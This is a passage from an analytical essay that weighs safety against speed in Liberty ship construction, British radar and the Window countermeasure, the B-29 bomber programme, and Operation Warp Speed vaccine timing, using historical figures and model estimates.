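Thompson also estimated the labour lost to the fractures. He assumed that a class I fracture took 150,000 hours of labour to repair and kept the ship out of service for two months of an average 30. A class II fracture took 50,000 hours and one month. He counted the lost months as a share of the labour that had gone into building the ship.

For a ship built in 350,000 hours, a class I fracture therefore costs

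150,000 + (2 ÷ 30) × 350,000 ≈ 173,000 hours.

With a one-in-three chance of a fracture, the expected repair labour is about 58,000 hours a ship, even if every fracture is class I. Using the yard's total labour instead of direct labour raises this to about 60,000. Only 19 of Calship's 63 fractured ships had class I fractures, and with that mix the expected repair labour is about 32,000 hours. The yard had cut direct labour by 900,000 hours a ship. Thompson admits to some "creative guesswork" in these assumptions, but repairs would have to take many times more labour than he assumed to cancel that saving.

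The result looks similar when measured in time. At a one-in-three risk, the expected loss from fractures was 13 to 20 days of service per ship, while building time at Calship fell by 225 days between the first Liberty ship and the last.

But the yards made most of those savings without cutting corners. Calship laid its first keels while its yard was still being built, and Thompson attributes a 45% drop in hours over the first twenty ships to the yard's completion. About two thirds of the investment came after the first two rounds of spending. It paid for things like bigger cranes, more workshop space and better welding equipment, none of which would have kept a yard from inspecting its welds properly.

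The labour lost to the fractures should be compared with the hours saved by careless work alone, which Thompson did not measure. To break even in labour, carelessness had to save between 32,000 and 60,000 hours a ship, or roughly 4% to 7% of the total reduction of 900,000 hours. It plausibly saved that much, but the margin is far smaller than it would be if carelessness were credited with the whole reduction. Thompson's accounts left only about 5% of the reduction unexplained. If carelessness accounts for all of that remainder and nothing more, it saved about 45,000 hours a ship, and the trade came out roughly even. The saving was larger if some of the effect of carelessness is mixed in with that of the new welding machines, as it may be.

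This calculation leaves out deaths. The war was killing many thousands of people a day, so a programme that shortened it by even one day would have saved far more lives than the 26 lost. This argument works only if the shortcut delivered ships that the Allies needed and would not otherwise have had in time. Without that condition, it would justify almost any shortcut in any wartime factory.

### What the extra ships were worth

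The world lost 6.4 million tons of merchant shipping in the first half of 1942, measured by carrying capacity, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021). The Maritime Commission had planned to build only 5 million tons in the whole year. In July new construction nearly matched sinkings for the first time. It exceeded them in September, fell behind in November, and exceeded them every month from December onwards. American yards delivered 8.1 million tons in 1942 and 19.2 million in 1943.

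Shipbuilding was only one side of this contest, since preventing a sinking saved as much tonnage as building a replacement added. Buck reports that in early 1942 ships sailing alone from Halifax and Freetown were lost at a rate of 14.6%, compared with 5.5% for North Atlantic convoys. He attributes the variation in losses during the war to many factors, including tactics, sensors, weapons, intelligence and training. Histories of the campaign usually attribute Germany's withdrawal of its U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes in May 1943 to escorts, long-range aircraft and codebreaking rather than merchant shipbuilding. Naval Gazing credits both shipbuilders and better anti-submarine work for a decisive win on tonnage.

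Construction overtook sinkings months before the U-boats withdrew, which supports giving shipbuilding a good share of the credit. But hurried welding may not have been the best way to get more tonnage. Buck says that the lack of a coastal blackout and radio discipline made American losses worse in early 1942. If better precautions had prevented a tenth of the sinkings in those six months, the Allies would have kept 640,000 tons of shipping, equal to about 60 Liberty ships.

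The timing also weakens the case for the most extreme haste. Calship's labour productivity was approaching its peak in the winter of 1942–43, just as construction was permanently overtaking sinkings. Speed still mattered, because the Allies needed ships to carry their offensives overseas. But by the summer of 1942 the shipbuilding programme was short of steel, and in July the Commission cancelled a huge new yard in New Orleans partly for that reason. With steel limiting output, finishing each ship faster freed workers and berths but did not produce many more ships. The ships built fastest therefore carried the highest risk of cracking at a time when each day saved was probably worth less than it had been in the spring of 1942.

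The Army accepted a further risk by carrying troops in converted Liberty ships. The Truman Committee reports that planners recognised the danger and meant to keep these ships in convoys and in areas with little enemy activity. By mid-1944 the policy had allowed the Army to send more than 800,000 additional troops overseas, with no deaths that the committee could attribute to the conversions. That record is weak evidence that the risk was low, but the benefit is much easier to identify than that of a hurried weld. The authorities later required crack-stopping straps on all-welded Liberty ships that carried troops.

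### Could the fixes have come sooner?

The first clear warning came on a cold morning in February 1942, when a welder working on the Ocean Justice, a ship that an American yard was building for Britain, watched cracks spread through the steel. Repairs delayed the launch by two months. Sinclair dates the next major incidents to 10 and 11 November 1942, and by 12 January 1943 serious cracks had been reported on another ten ships. The Schenectady broke four days later. Thompson points out that it was the first ship to fail in full view of a large city, and the first to attract wide attention. The earlier fractures were mostly near misses, and only this spectacular failure produced a general response.

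After that the authorities quickly ordered important design changes, between February and April 1943, long before anyone fully understood the steel. Some of the remedies didn't require that understanding, including the crack arrester, a long slot cut in the plating and covered with a riveted strap. It stops a spreading crack much as the edge of a riveted plate does. Yards could easily add arresters to new ships, but fitting them to finished ships was expensive, and about 1,000 Liberty ships eventually needed it.

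The changes do not seem to have slowed production. Calship set its record of 31 days and 406,000 total labour hours with a ship delivered on 30 June 1943, after the new rules took effect. Some further evidence comes from Bethlehem-Fairfield, a Baltimore yard that kept some riveting in its hulls. Sinclair says its ships cracked much less often.

| Yard | Days to build its last Liberty ship | Total labour hours for that ship |
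|---|---|---|
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 40 | 465,000 |
| Calship | 48 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 27 | 352,000 |
| Oregon | 25 | 530,000 |

By the end, Bethlehem-Fairfield was slightly faster than Calship but much slower than the yards at Richmond and in Oregon, so riveting may have slowed it somewhat. Some investigators also suspected that its parent company, a steelmaker, was sending it the best steel.

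It would be unfair to expect the authorities to have redesigned the fleet in February 1942 because of cracks in one unfinished ship. By late November, after serious fractures had appeared in ships at sea, they had enough evidence to try rounding the hatch corners and adding crack arresters on new hulls. That would have brought the changes forward by perhaps three or four months, when the yards were launching ships faster than ever. Calship alone laid about 130 keels between June 1942 and the spring of 1943. The Liberty programme as a whole was very probably worth its risks, but many of the ships built that winter could have been built just as quickly with less harm.

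## Military histories: radar and the B-29 bomber

American yards built thousands of Liberty ships, so Thompson could compare ships built in a hurry with ships built more slowly. Few wartime decisions allow such a comparison. Britain built one chain of radar stations before the Battle of Britain, and the United States rushed one new bomber, the B-29, into the war against Japan. Judgments of both projects depend on official papers, later histories and participants' memoirs.

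### Chain Home and the "third best"

In January 1935 the British government asked Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" could destroy aircraft. He said it could not, but thought radio waves might detect them. On 26 February his team picked up a BBC signal that had bounced off a bomber (Glueckstein 2022).

The government then moved quickly. According to *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* (Lynch, 2019), it authorised a line of coastal stations that September, the same month Watson-Watt demonstrated the pulse method they would use. The stations began continuous service in spring 1938, and by September 1939 there were 20 along most of the east coast. The system, known as Chain Home, cost about £10 million. It could detect aircraft up to 120 miles away and gave roughly 20 minutes' warning of a raid.

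The early stations had serious faults. They missed aircraft flying below 1,000 feet, and operators had to make complex calculations to locate a raid. The stations also faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps had to track bombers by eye once they had crossed the coast, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*. The museum adds that operators sometimes misread the signals and gave pilots the wrong height or number of enemy aircraft, which could endanger the pilots. The government built the stations anyway and dealt with some of the faults later. Chain Home Low, a set of smaller stations introduced in 1939, could detect aircraft at 500 feet.

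The radar case mainly involved accepting an imperfect product, not trading safety for speed. A pilot sent to the wrong height by radar would usually have been worse off with no radar at all.

In June 1936 Watson-Watt told Churchill that work on radar was too slow, and blamed the Air Ministry for trying to run its normal procedures faster when it needed special ones. He did not want less testing, and in the same conversation complained that the ministry had never tested its direction-finding organisation in anything like war conditions. He thought the avoidable delays came from bureaucracy, and removing them would not have reduced safety.

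Watson-Watt's rule about giving the forces the "third best" should also be treated with some caution as evidence. Glueckstein takes it from his 1959 memoir, in which Watson-Watt called his early preference for imperfect designs "then unconscious". The rule describes what the radar team did, but he put it into words after the work had begun, and the memoir appeared long after people knew that the gamble had worked.

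### How much radar mattered in 1940

Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* makes the strongest numerical claim for Chain Home, that it made the British fighter force at least three times as effective. It argues that no target in Britain was more than about 20 minutes' flight from the coast, so fighters without radar would have had to patrol constantly to catch bombers in time. With radar, they could wait on the ground until controllers needed them. This could produce a factor of three if every fighter on patrol needed two more that were refuelling or on their way, because only a third of the force would then be in position at any moment.

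The calculation compares radar with standing patrols over every target, which the RAF could not have sustained and would not have attempted. Without radar, the RAF would probably have relied on coastal observers, decoded German messages and patrols over the most likely targets. That would have been worse than Chain Home, though perhaps not three times worse.

*Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997) goes further and calls radar's pivotal role in the battle a myth. It describes Chain Home as a technological dead end with serious shortcomings, and says Germany had some of the world's best radar designs in 1939. It attributes Britain's advantage to the command system that turned radar reports into orders to fighters. Adolf Galland, a German fighter general, also credited the combination of radar and fighter control, but Glueckstein found his tribute in Watson-Watt's memoir, which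 is not a neutral source for German opinion. Lynch thinks that without Chain Home the Germans might still have failed, but would probably have destroyed more fighters on the ground and dropped more bombs on cities.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A control room and early reports are of little use without each other, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. The best case for the "third best" may depend on the control system. Because the crude stations were running by spring 1938, the RAF had two years to learn to use them before the battle. A better set delivered in early 1940 would have left only months.

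### Window: the cost of waiting

Radar also produced a well-documented example of the opposite choice. British leaders held back a useful device, code-named "Window", because they thought it too dangerous to use. It consisted of bundles of metallised strips that bombers dropped to create false echoes on enemy radar.

By 1942 German night defences depended heavily on radar. The Canadian official history describes how an interception worked. Long-range sets gave early warning of a raid. Then one shorter-range set tracked a bomber and another tracked a German fighter, while a controller on the ground directed the fighter to about a mile behind its target. The fighter's own radar guided it from there until the pilot could see the bomber. Window could confuse the two shorter-range sets, the fighter's radar and the radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns.

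According to the British official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), the Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. They withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also blind the radar carried by night fighters. If the Germans copied it, Britain's night fighters might be unable to find German bombers, a reasonable fear only a year after the heavy bombing of British cities.

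It became much less reasonable over the following months. The device was common gossip in the RAF, and the *Daily Mirror* published a cartoon inspired by it. In October 1942 an intelligence report said it was "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle. The German bomber force was also weakening, and by June 1943 the Air Ministry thought the Germans could keep up steady attacks with only 10 to 15 long-range bombers.

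Even so, the head of Fighter Command still opposed Window in November 1942, and the deputy Bomber Command sent to the meeting did not press for it. In April 1943 officials discovered that too few strips were being made and that they were the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed Window again until after the invasion of Sicily. On 15 July Churchill took responsibility for using it, and bombers first dropped it on the night of 24 July, over Hamburg.

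Germany had meanwhile considered the same idea and rejected it for the same reason, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Each side was protecting a secret the other already knew. British leaders could not see the German files, but they had the October report, so the decision to wait is much harder to defend after that date.

Webster and Frankland's figures for major night raids allow a comparison of losses before and after:

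| Raids | Sorties | Aircraft missing | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July 1943, without Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Four raids on Hamburg, 24 July to 2 August | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July to 18 November, including Hamburg | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |

On the first night only 1.5% of the bombers failed to return. Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* quotes the writer Alfred Price, who estimated that Window saved at least 35 aircraft that night, assuming a normal loss rate of 6% over Hamburg. But German controllers soon stopped trying to direct each fighter to a particular bomber and instead broadcast the course and height of the whole bomber stream. By the fourth raid on Hamburg, nine days after the first, the loss rate had risen to 4%.

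In July 1943 Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that using Window might have saved 230 bombers and their crews since the beginning of April. The Chiefs of Staff that month put the figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Both estimates seem to repeat the assumption of a Bomber Command researcher, who had suggested in April that Window might save one aircraft in three. Each is about a third of the losses it was based on, 682 bombers for Portal and apparently 858 for the Chiefs. Neither covers the twelve months of waiting before April 1943.

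The later results suggest a smaller saving. If losses had stayed at the Ruhr rate of 4.7%, Bomber Command would have lost about 107 more aircraft between 24 July and 18 November, so the saving was 13%. But losses had been rising, and the rate on major raids in June was 5.4%, according to the Government of Canada's history. Against that rate, the saving was about 24%. A saving of 13% to 24% on the 858 bombers lost between April and mid-July would have been roughly 110 to 210 aircraft, most with a crew of seven.

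Even this range is uncertain. After July the bombers often flew further into Germany, which gave night fighters more time to attack, but many of their targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr. Using Window earlier would also have let the Germans adapt earlier, so some of the bombers saved in the spring might have been lost in the autumn.

These estimates count only aircraft and their crews. Webster and Frankland say Window enabled Bomber Command to concentrate on a single city long enough to devastate it. The Canadian history estimates that British bombing killed 9,100 German civilians in June 1943 and 45,000 in July. If those deaths are counted as harm rather than as a means of winning, it is much less obvious that the delay was a mistake.

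### The magnetron dispute

The British had a similar argument over the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful, very short radio waves. It made possible H2S, a radar that showed bomber crews the ground below, but the Germans could capture the magnetron if a bomber carrying it was shot down over Germany.

In an interview on Web of Stories, a scientist who worked on the H2S radar recalls that by December 1942 two squadrons had it installed in 14 aircraft. The responsible minister ruled that they could not fly it over enemy territory until the Russians held the line of the Volga. The scientist also remembers a tense visit by American physicists, who said that H2S did not work. They regarded the magnetron as a war-winner and feared that Germany would use a captured one against the Allies.

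The case for waiting was better here than with Window, because the Allies believed Germany did not have the magnetron. The wait was also short, as Bomber Command began using H2S in January 1943, only weeks after the aircraft were ready. Little was lost in that time, since early H2S raids were disappointing. At Munich and Stuttgart that spring, fewer than a third of the bombers appeared to have come within three miles of the aiming point. The evidence for the dispute itself is thinner, because the scientist was recalling an argument he had taken part in, and he only guesses at the minister's motives.

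### Building the B-29 before it worked

The B-29 put lives at risk more directly. It was the most advanced bomber of the war, with a pressurised cabin, remotely controlled guns and a new kind of wing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012) estimates that each major feature might normally have taken five years to test. The programme cost $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the atomic bomb.

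The Army Air Corps issued its challenge to Boeing in February 1940. Builders broke ground for a huge factory in Wichita, Kansas, in June 1941, and it was partly operating a year later. The first B-29 did not fly until September 1942. By then the Army had ordered more than 1,500, and The Aviationist's *B-29 Strategic Operations against Japan Part 1* (2025) puts the number authorised in 1942 at 1,664.

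The B-29's weakest part was its engine, the Wright R-3350. It had first run in 1937, but its maker chose to spend money on mass-producing older models and did not test it fully. The engine cooled badly, its upper cylinders received too little oil, and its many magnesium parts fed any fire that started. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle. The crash killed about 20 people on the ground and everyone on board, including Boeing's chief test pilot, Edmund Allen.

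Factories built the B-29 while engineers were still correcting its design. Workers made changes on the assembly line as faults appeared, but passing the same changes to the other factories was difficult. Newly finished B-29s therefore flew straight to modification centres for rebuilding. In November 1943 President Roosevelt promised the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek that B-29s would bomb Japan from China by the following spring. By then the factories had produced fewer than 100, and only about 15% of those could fly.

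When General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, visited Kansas on 9 March 1944, he found no B-29s ready for combat. He gave the aircraft priority over every other Air Forces programme. In what became known as the Battle of Kansas, Boeing sent 600 workers to join military mechanics, who were working outdoors in temperatures as low as −19°C. They strengthened airframes, replaced whole rudders and resoldered thousands of electrical connections. By 15 April, 150 aircraft were ready.

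Some remedies for the overheating engines were simple. Engineers found that slightly smaller cowl flaps, the panels that control airflow around an engine, improved cooling. Pilots learned to fly level briefly after take-off before climbing, because the extra speed cooled the engines and made fires less likely. Neither change needed a new engine or a long pause in production, so earlier testing could plausibly have saved aircraft without delaying the programme much.

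### Losses from accidents

In the first raid on Japan from China, in June 1944, crashes were a greater danger to crews than anti-aircraft fire. Of the 68 bombers that took off, seven crashed and anti-aircraft fire brought down one.

The usual figure for B-29 losses in the war against Japan is 414. A book quoted in an online discussion, *B-29 losses in ww2* (2002), attributes 147 of these to anti-aircraft fire and fighters, and reports 3,015 aircrew dead, wounded or missing. The 6th Bomb Group's *100 Flak and Bullet Holes from One Mission* attributes 267 to engine fires, mechanical failures and crashes on take-off. The two numbers add up to exactly 414, so the 267 may be every loss not attributed to enemy action, which would also include aircraft that ran out of fuel, hit bad weather or got lost.

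Neither figure is an official count. The split between 147 and 267 is best treated as approximate until it is reconciled with the Army Air Forces' statistical digest of December 1945, which classifies B-29 losses by cause and was re-released in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011). The digest has weaknesses too. According to a section reproduced on ibiblio as *Aircraft and Equipment*, units overseas had more trouble reporting than units at home. And when a bomber vanished over the ocean, often nobody could say whether engine failure or enemy fire had brought it down. Abraham Wald's study of damaged aircraft had a similar gap in its evidence.

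Accidents were common in every part of the wartime air force, so the rush can't be blamed for all 267 losses. Tillman (2011) reports that the Army lost 43,581 aircraft overseas, 20,633 of them (47%) to non-combat causes. For B-29s, the share was 64%, if the split is right. The gap suggests that the B-29 was unusually dangerous to its own crews, but the categories don't quite match. Tillman's combat figure covers all aircraft lost on combat missions, which can include losses from engine failure, while the B-29 figure covers only aircraft brought down by the enemy. B-29 crews also flew very long distances over water with heavy loads, and would have had accidents even in a well-tested aircraft.

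Many more people died in training. Army flying accidents inside the United States killed roughly 15,000 people during the war, across all types of aircraft. Some of them died because the Army trained huge numbers of pilots quickly, but the total doesn't show how many deaths a slower programme would have prevented.

British records give a better idea of how much inexperience could raise losses in combat. In three very large raids in 1942, Bomber Command sent training crews alongside its regular squadrons. The training units lost aircraft on 5.1% of their sorties, compared with 3.4% for the regular groups, according to the Canadian history. The training units may also have flown older aircraft, so inexperience may not explain the whole difference.

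### What the haste bought

If the Army had waited for the B-29's first flight before starting the Wichita factory, construction would have begun about 15 months later. If everything else had slipped by the same amount, the first 150 combat-ready bombers would have appeared in July 1945, a month before Japan surrendered. On this estimate, ordering early allowed a large bombing campaign instead of almost none, though the risk was mainly financial.

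The real trade of safety for speed was sending the bombers into combat before their engines were reliable, and it gained much less. The bases in China depended on fuel flown over the Himalayas, and a B-29 had to make about seven supply trips for each combat mission. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar inquiry, concluded that the raids from China were too light and inaccurate to achieve significant results. It reported that they dropped about 800 tons of bombs on the Japanese home islands. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 11,000 tons "on Japan", a figure that probably includes targets elsewhere in Asia.

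The B-29s became effective only after American forces captured the Mariana Islands, where the first base opened in late November 1944, more than seven months after the Battle of Kansas. If the Army had spent most of that time fixing and testing engines, it would have lost little useful bombing. But it would have broken Roosevelt's promise to China, which he feared might leave the war. Crews would also have arrived in the Marianas with less experience, and General Curtis LeMay, who later directed the fire raids on Japanese cities, could not have tried out his methods from China. Deploying the bombers early therefore had real benefits, but the Army could probably have gained them with fewer crashes in 1944.

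Historians still disagree about whether the B-29 shortened the war. Haulman (1999), in *Hitting Home*, writes that strategic bombing contributed "very heavily" to Japan's decision to surrender. An article in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* argues that victory might have come much later without Arnold's pressure, because only the B-29 could deliver the atomic bombs. Both sources have ties to the institution they are judging. The US Air Force's history programme published *Hitting Home*, and a retired Air Force colonel wrote the magazine article.

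The atomic bomb also does less to justify the rush in early 1944 than it may seem, because it was not ready until the summer of 1945 and only a few aircraft were needed to deliver it. The fire raids that began in March 1945 needed hundreds of aircraft, so they are a better reason to value an early B-29, at least for someone who accepts the harm they did. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Japan Devastated* reports that the raids left millions of people homeless.

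The Bombing Survey thought that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet declaration of war or a planned invasion. Some historians give more weight to the naval blockade or to the Soviet attack in August. Bombing, blockade, atomic weapons and the Soviet attack all affected Japan within the same few months, so no one can know when it would have surrendered without the B-29. Estimates of how much time the bomber saved range from almost nothing to many months, and the number of lives its hurried development might have saved varies just as widely.

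## Models of what would have happened: Operation Warp Speed

Because many countries recorded COVID-19 deaths and vaccinations day by day, epidemiologists can estimate how many people would have died if vaccination had started on a different date. They build a model that reproduces the epidemic, change the start date, and count the deaths again. The results look more precise than any verdict on a wartime programme such as the B-29, but they depend heavily on guesses about how people would have behaved without a vaccine.

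### How the programme saved time

A vaccine developer normally finishes each stage before paying for the next. Small trials check safety and dose, a large trial tests whether the vaccine works, a regulator reviews the results, and only then does the company expand production. Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, changed this sequence in four ways:

- Overlapping trials: the government helped companies prepare their large trials while the first small ones were only getting started.
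- Early factories: companies built production lines and made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.
- Several candidates: the programme backed six vaccines, using three different technologies.
- Guaranteed purchases: the government ordered doses in advance, so a company that succeeded was sure of a buyer.

D'Souza and Snyder, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, show why the mix of technologies mattered. In mid-2020 the four most advanced candidates in the world each had an estimated 29% chance of success. If their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success was 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75%. But three of the four used the same method, inactivated virus, and might all fail for the same reason, which cut the probability to 63%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine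 had only a 22% chance of success. Trying the candidates one after another would have been cheaper, but at a year each, trying all four would have taken four years.

All this cost about $18 billion. In *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine*, a Stanford teaching case, Thiagaraj and Schulman (2021) put the original budget at nearly $10 billion and the original goal at 300 million doses by January 2021. The programme missed that goal by a wide margin. Of the extra money, $6 billion came from a stockpile fund meant for protective equipment and ventilators.

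### The safety evidence it gave up

Those four steps risked money but not patients' safety. Safety was traded for speed at the end, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, agreed to consider emergency authorisation once researchers had followed at least half of a trial's participants for two months after their last dose. The FDA usually wants six months or more for a full licence, so the shortcut saved about four months by giving up about four months of follow-up.

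Two serious side effects came to light after authorisation. One was blood clotting combined with a low platelet count, after vaccines that use a harmless adenovirus to carry genetic instructions (AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's). The other was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the mRNA vaccines (Pfizer's and Moderna's). Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, collected these rates from other studies:

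| Side effect | Rate | Share of cases that were fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting, ages 18 to 49 | 20.3 per million doses | 50% at first, 5% once doctors recognised it |
| Clotting, older people | 10.9 per million doses | As above |
| Myocarditis, children and adolescents | Under 150 per million | 1% to 4% |

Myocarditis mostly affected males under 40, especially after a second dose. The United States never authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine. By March 2022, the FDA had confirmed 60 clotting cases (about three per million doses) and nine deaths after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. It restricted that vaccine in May 2022.

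Waiting longer would probably not have revealed either problem. The biggest trials gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people. Even at 20.3 cases per million, a group that size would average only 0.4 clotting cases. Both conditions also tend to appear within days or weeks of a dose, so watching the same volunteers for another four months would have added little. Detecting these conditions took far more people, which in practice meant mass vaccination with good monitoring.

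Early authorisation did permanently end the trials' randomised comparisons, because companies soon offered the vaccine to volunteers who had received a placebo. Later studies of how well the vaccines worked mostly compared people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not, and the first group tends to be healthier to begin with.

Waiting would have led to many more deaths. *Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths* (Gupta, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) compared vaccination rates and deaths across American states and estimated that vaccination had averted 139,393 deaths by May 9, 2021. The figure is approximate because states that vaccinated quickly may have differed in other ways. But a four-month delay would have moved the first vaccinations to mid-April, too late to prevent more than a small part of those deaths.

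The balance was much closer for young people. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the vaccines averted 2.5 million deaths worldwide, while known side effects killed about 20,000 people, three quarters of them very frail nursing home residents. Only about 2,100 of the averted deaths were among people under 30. They put this at one death averted per 100,000 doses if the under-30s received a sixth of all doses, but their totals give about one per million. If clotting occurs 20.3 times per million doses and 5% of cases are fatal, it also kills about one person per million doses. On this low estimate of the benefit, an adenovirus vaccine could do a young adult as much harm as good, and Britain started offering people under 40 a different vaccine in May 2021.

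The case for giving young people mRNA vaccines was stronger at the time. In mid-2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths, and cause about 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis.

### Moving the date in a model

Estimates of what an earlier vaccine would have achieved usually come from a model that sorts a population into people who can catch the virus, people who are incubating it, people who are infectious and people who have recovered. The method has four steps:

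1. Estimate how easily the virus spread in each week, by adjusting the model until its deaths match the recorded ones. The result reflects lockdowns and caution as well as the virus itself.
2. Move the vaccination campaign to an earlier date, or remove it.
3. Run the epidemic again with everything else unchanged.
4. Subtract one death toll from the other.

The Imperial College estimate of what vaccines within 100 days would have achieved used this method. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled vaccination starting 232 days earlier, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome, in 180 countries and territories, not including China. They estimated that this would have averted 8.33 million more deaths by the end of 2021. Only 1.33 million of those were in high-income countries, which had vaccinated many people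 before the Delta variant arrived.

The third step is the weak point, because governments with a vaccine in April 2020 would not have kept every restriction they imposed without one. Barnsley and colleagues tested this by modelling countries that reopened within two months of reaching a vaccination target. Deaths averted fell to 5.76 million, but countries also had 70 fewer days of restrictions on average. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which proposed the 100-day goal, helped fund the study.

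Więcek and colleagues, whose British results appeared earlier, also modelled the United States. They estimated that having vaccines 30 days sooner would have meant about 53,000 fewer American deaths by July 2021, and having them 90 days sooner about 130,000 fewer. The first 30 days would have saved an average of nearly 1,800 lives a day, and the next 60 about 1,300 a day. In Britain, the later part of the head start would have saved more lives per day than the earlier part. Estimates of lives saved per day therefore can't be carried over from one country to another, even for the same vaccine and the same winter.

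Governments can also lose time after a vaccine exists. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* found that vaccination in Brazil saved more than 58,000 people over 60 in about seven months, and that an earlier start would have saved another 47,000. In Rio de Janeiro, starting 30 days sooner and vaccinating about 25% faster would have prevented 31,657 deaths, according to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*. By then other countries were already using vaccines on a large scale, so most of this delay added no safety.

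### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of lives saved in the United States vary widely. Vilches, Moghadas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns*, simulated the country without vaccines and found about 241,000 more deaths by the end of June 2021. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, put the number at 279,000 in July 2021 and at nearly 1.1 million that December, after Delta had spread. Its later estimate was 2.3 million by March 2022.

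At the low end, Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025) estimated that vaccines and treatments together saved 99,873 lives between April 2021 and March 2022 (*The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*, a University of Chicago working paper). They calculated this from excess deaths (deaths above the normal number for the time of year) rather than by simulating an epidemic. They scaled the excess deaths in the second half of 2020 up to a full year, then subtracted the excess deaths that occurred once vaccines were widespread.

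| | Excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Late 2020, scaled to twelve months | 613,995 |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 514,122 |
| Difference | 99,873 |

This before-and-after comparison has the advantage of including the extra deaths that occurred because vaccinated people went out more and spread the virus. But it assumes that 2021 without vaccines would have been no worse than late 2020. It probably would have been worse, because Delta and Omicron spread much more easily than the earlier virus, so the estimate is probably too low. The working paper also credits vaccines and treatments with $933.1 billion in restored economic activity. That figure is the whole rise in GDP between the two periods, although government stimulus and ordinary recovery must have produced some of it.

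The global estimates differ even more. The best known is from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million using reported COVID-19 deaths, 19.8 million using excess deaths | 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) |
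| Deaths averted before Omicron | Nearly all of them | 1.1 million |
| Infections without vaccines | Simulated, with contact patterns unchanged | 20% of vaccinated people by November 2021 |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | Included | Left out |

The headline numbers differ by a factor of six to eight, but they cover different periods. Before Omicron the gap is at least thirteenfold.

Ioannidis and colleagues estimate the lives saved in each age group without simulating an epidemic. They multiply the number of people vaccinated before any infection by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of those who would have died, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. For the roughly 598 million people in their sixties, they assume that 46% were vaccinated before any infection, that 20% of those would otherwise have caught the virus, that 0.5% of infections would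 have been fatal, and that the vaccine prevented 75% of deaths. This gives roughly 200,000 lives saved in that age group.

The 20% is the most questionable number. By November 2021 about 44% of the world's population had already had the virus, despite vaccines and restrictions, so 20% may be too low for unprotected people exposed to Delta. Doubling it also doubles the estimate of lives saved before Omicron, but only to about 2.2 million. The rest of the gap comes from the death rates, the effectiveness of the vaccines and the protection of unvaccinated people. The protection of unvaccinated people explains little of it, because Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of their 19.8 million to direct protection.

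Their high figure depends more on holding behaviour constant. Rich countries relaxed restrictions because people had been vaccinated. The simulation without vaccines keeps the same relaxed behaviour, as though governments would have reopened during a Delta wave with nobody vaccinated. It estimates 31.4 million deaths in a year, about five times the number in the pandemic's first eleven months. Some countries would surely have reimposed restrictions before deaths rose that high. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this because no one could predict how countries would have responded.

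A third approach, based on observed excess deaths, gives a figure nearer the low end. USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign Saved 2.4 Million Lives* describes a working paper that estimated 2.4 million lives saved in 141 countries from January to August 2021. That period leaves out much of the Delta wave and all of Omicron, so a full-year figure would be higher. The true number for the first year is probably several million, well above the estimate from Ioannidis and colleagues and well below 19.8 million.

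The disagreement barely affects whether the vaccines were worth their cost. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimated that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion and produced benefits of $6.43 trillion to $64.3 trillion. They took their health benefits from the model by Watson and colleagues, so their result doesn't independently support that model. But even if the vaccines averted only an eighteenth as many deaths, which is roughly what Ioannidis and colleagues imply for that year, the lowest benefit would still be more than four times the cost.

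### The vaccine, the head start and the programme

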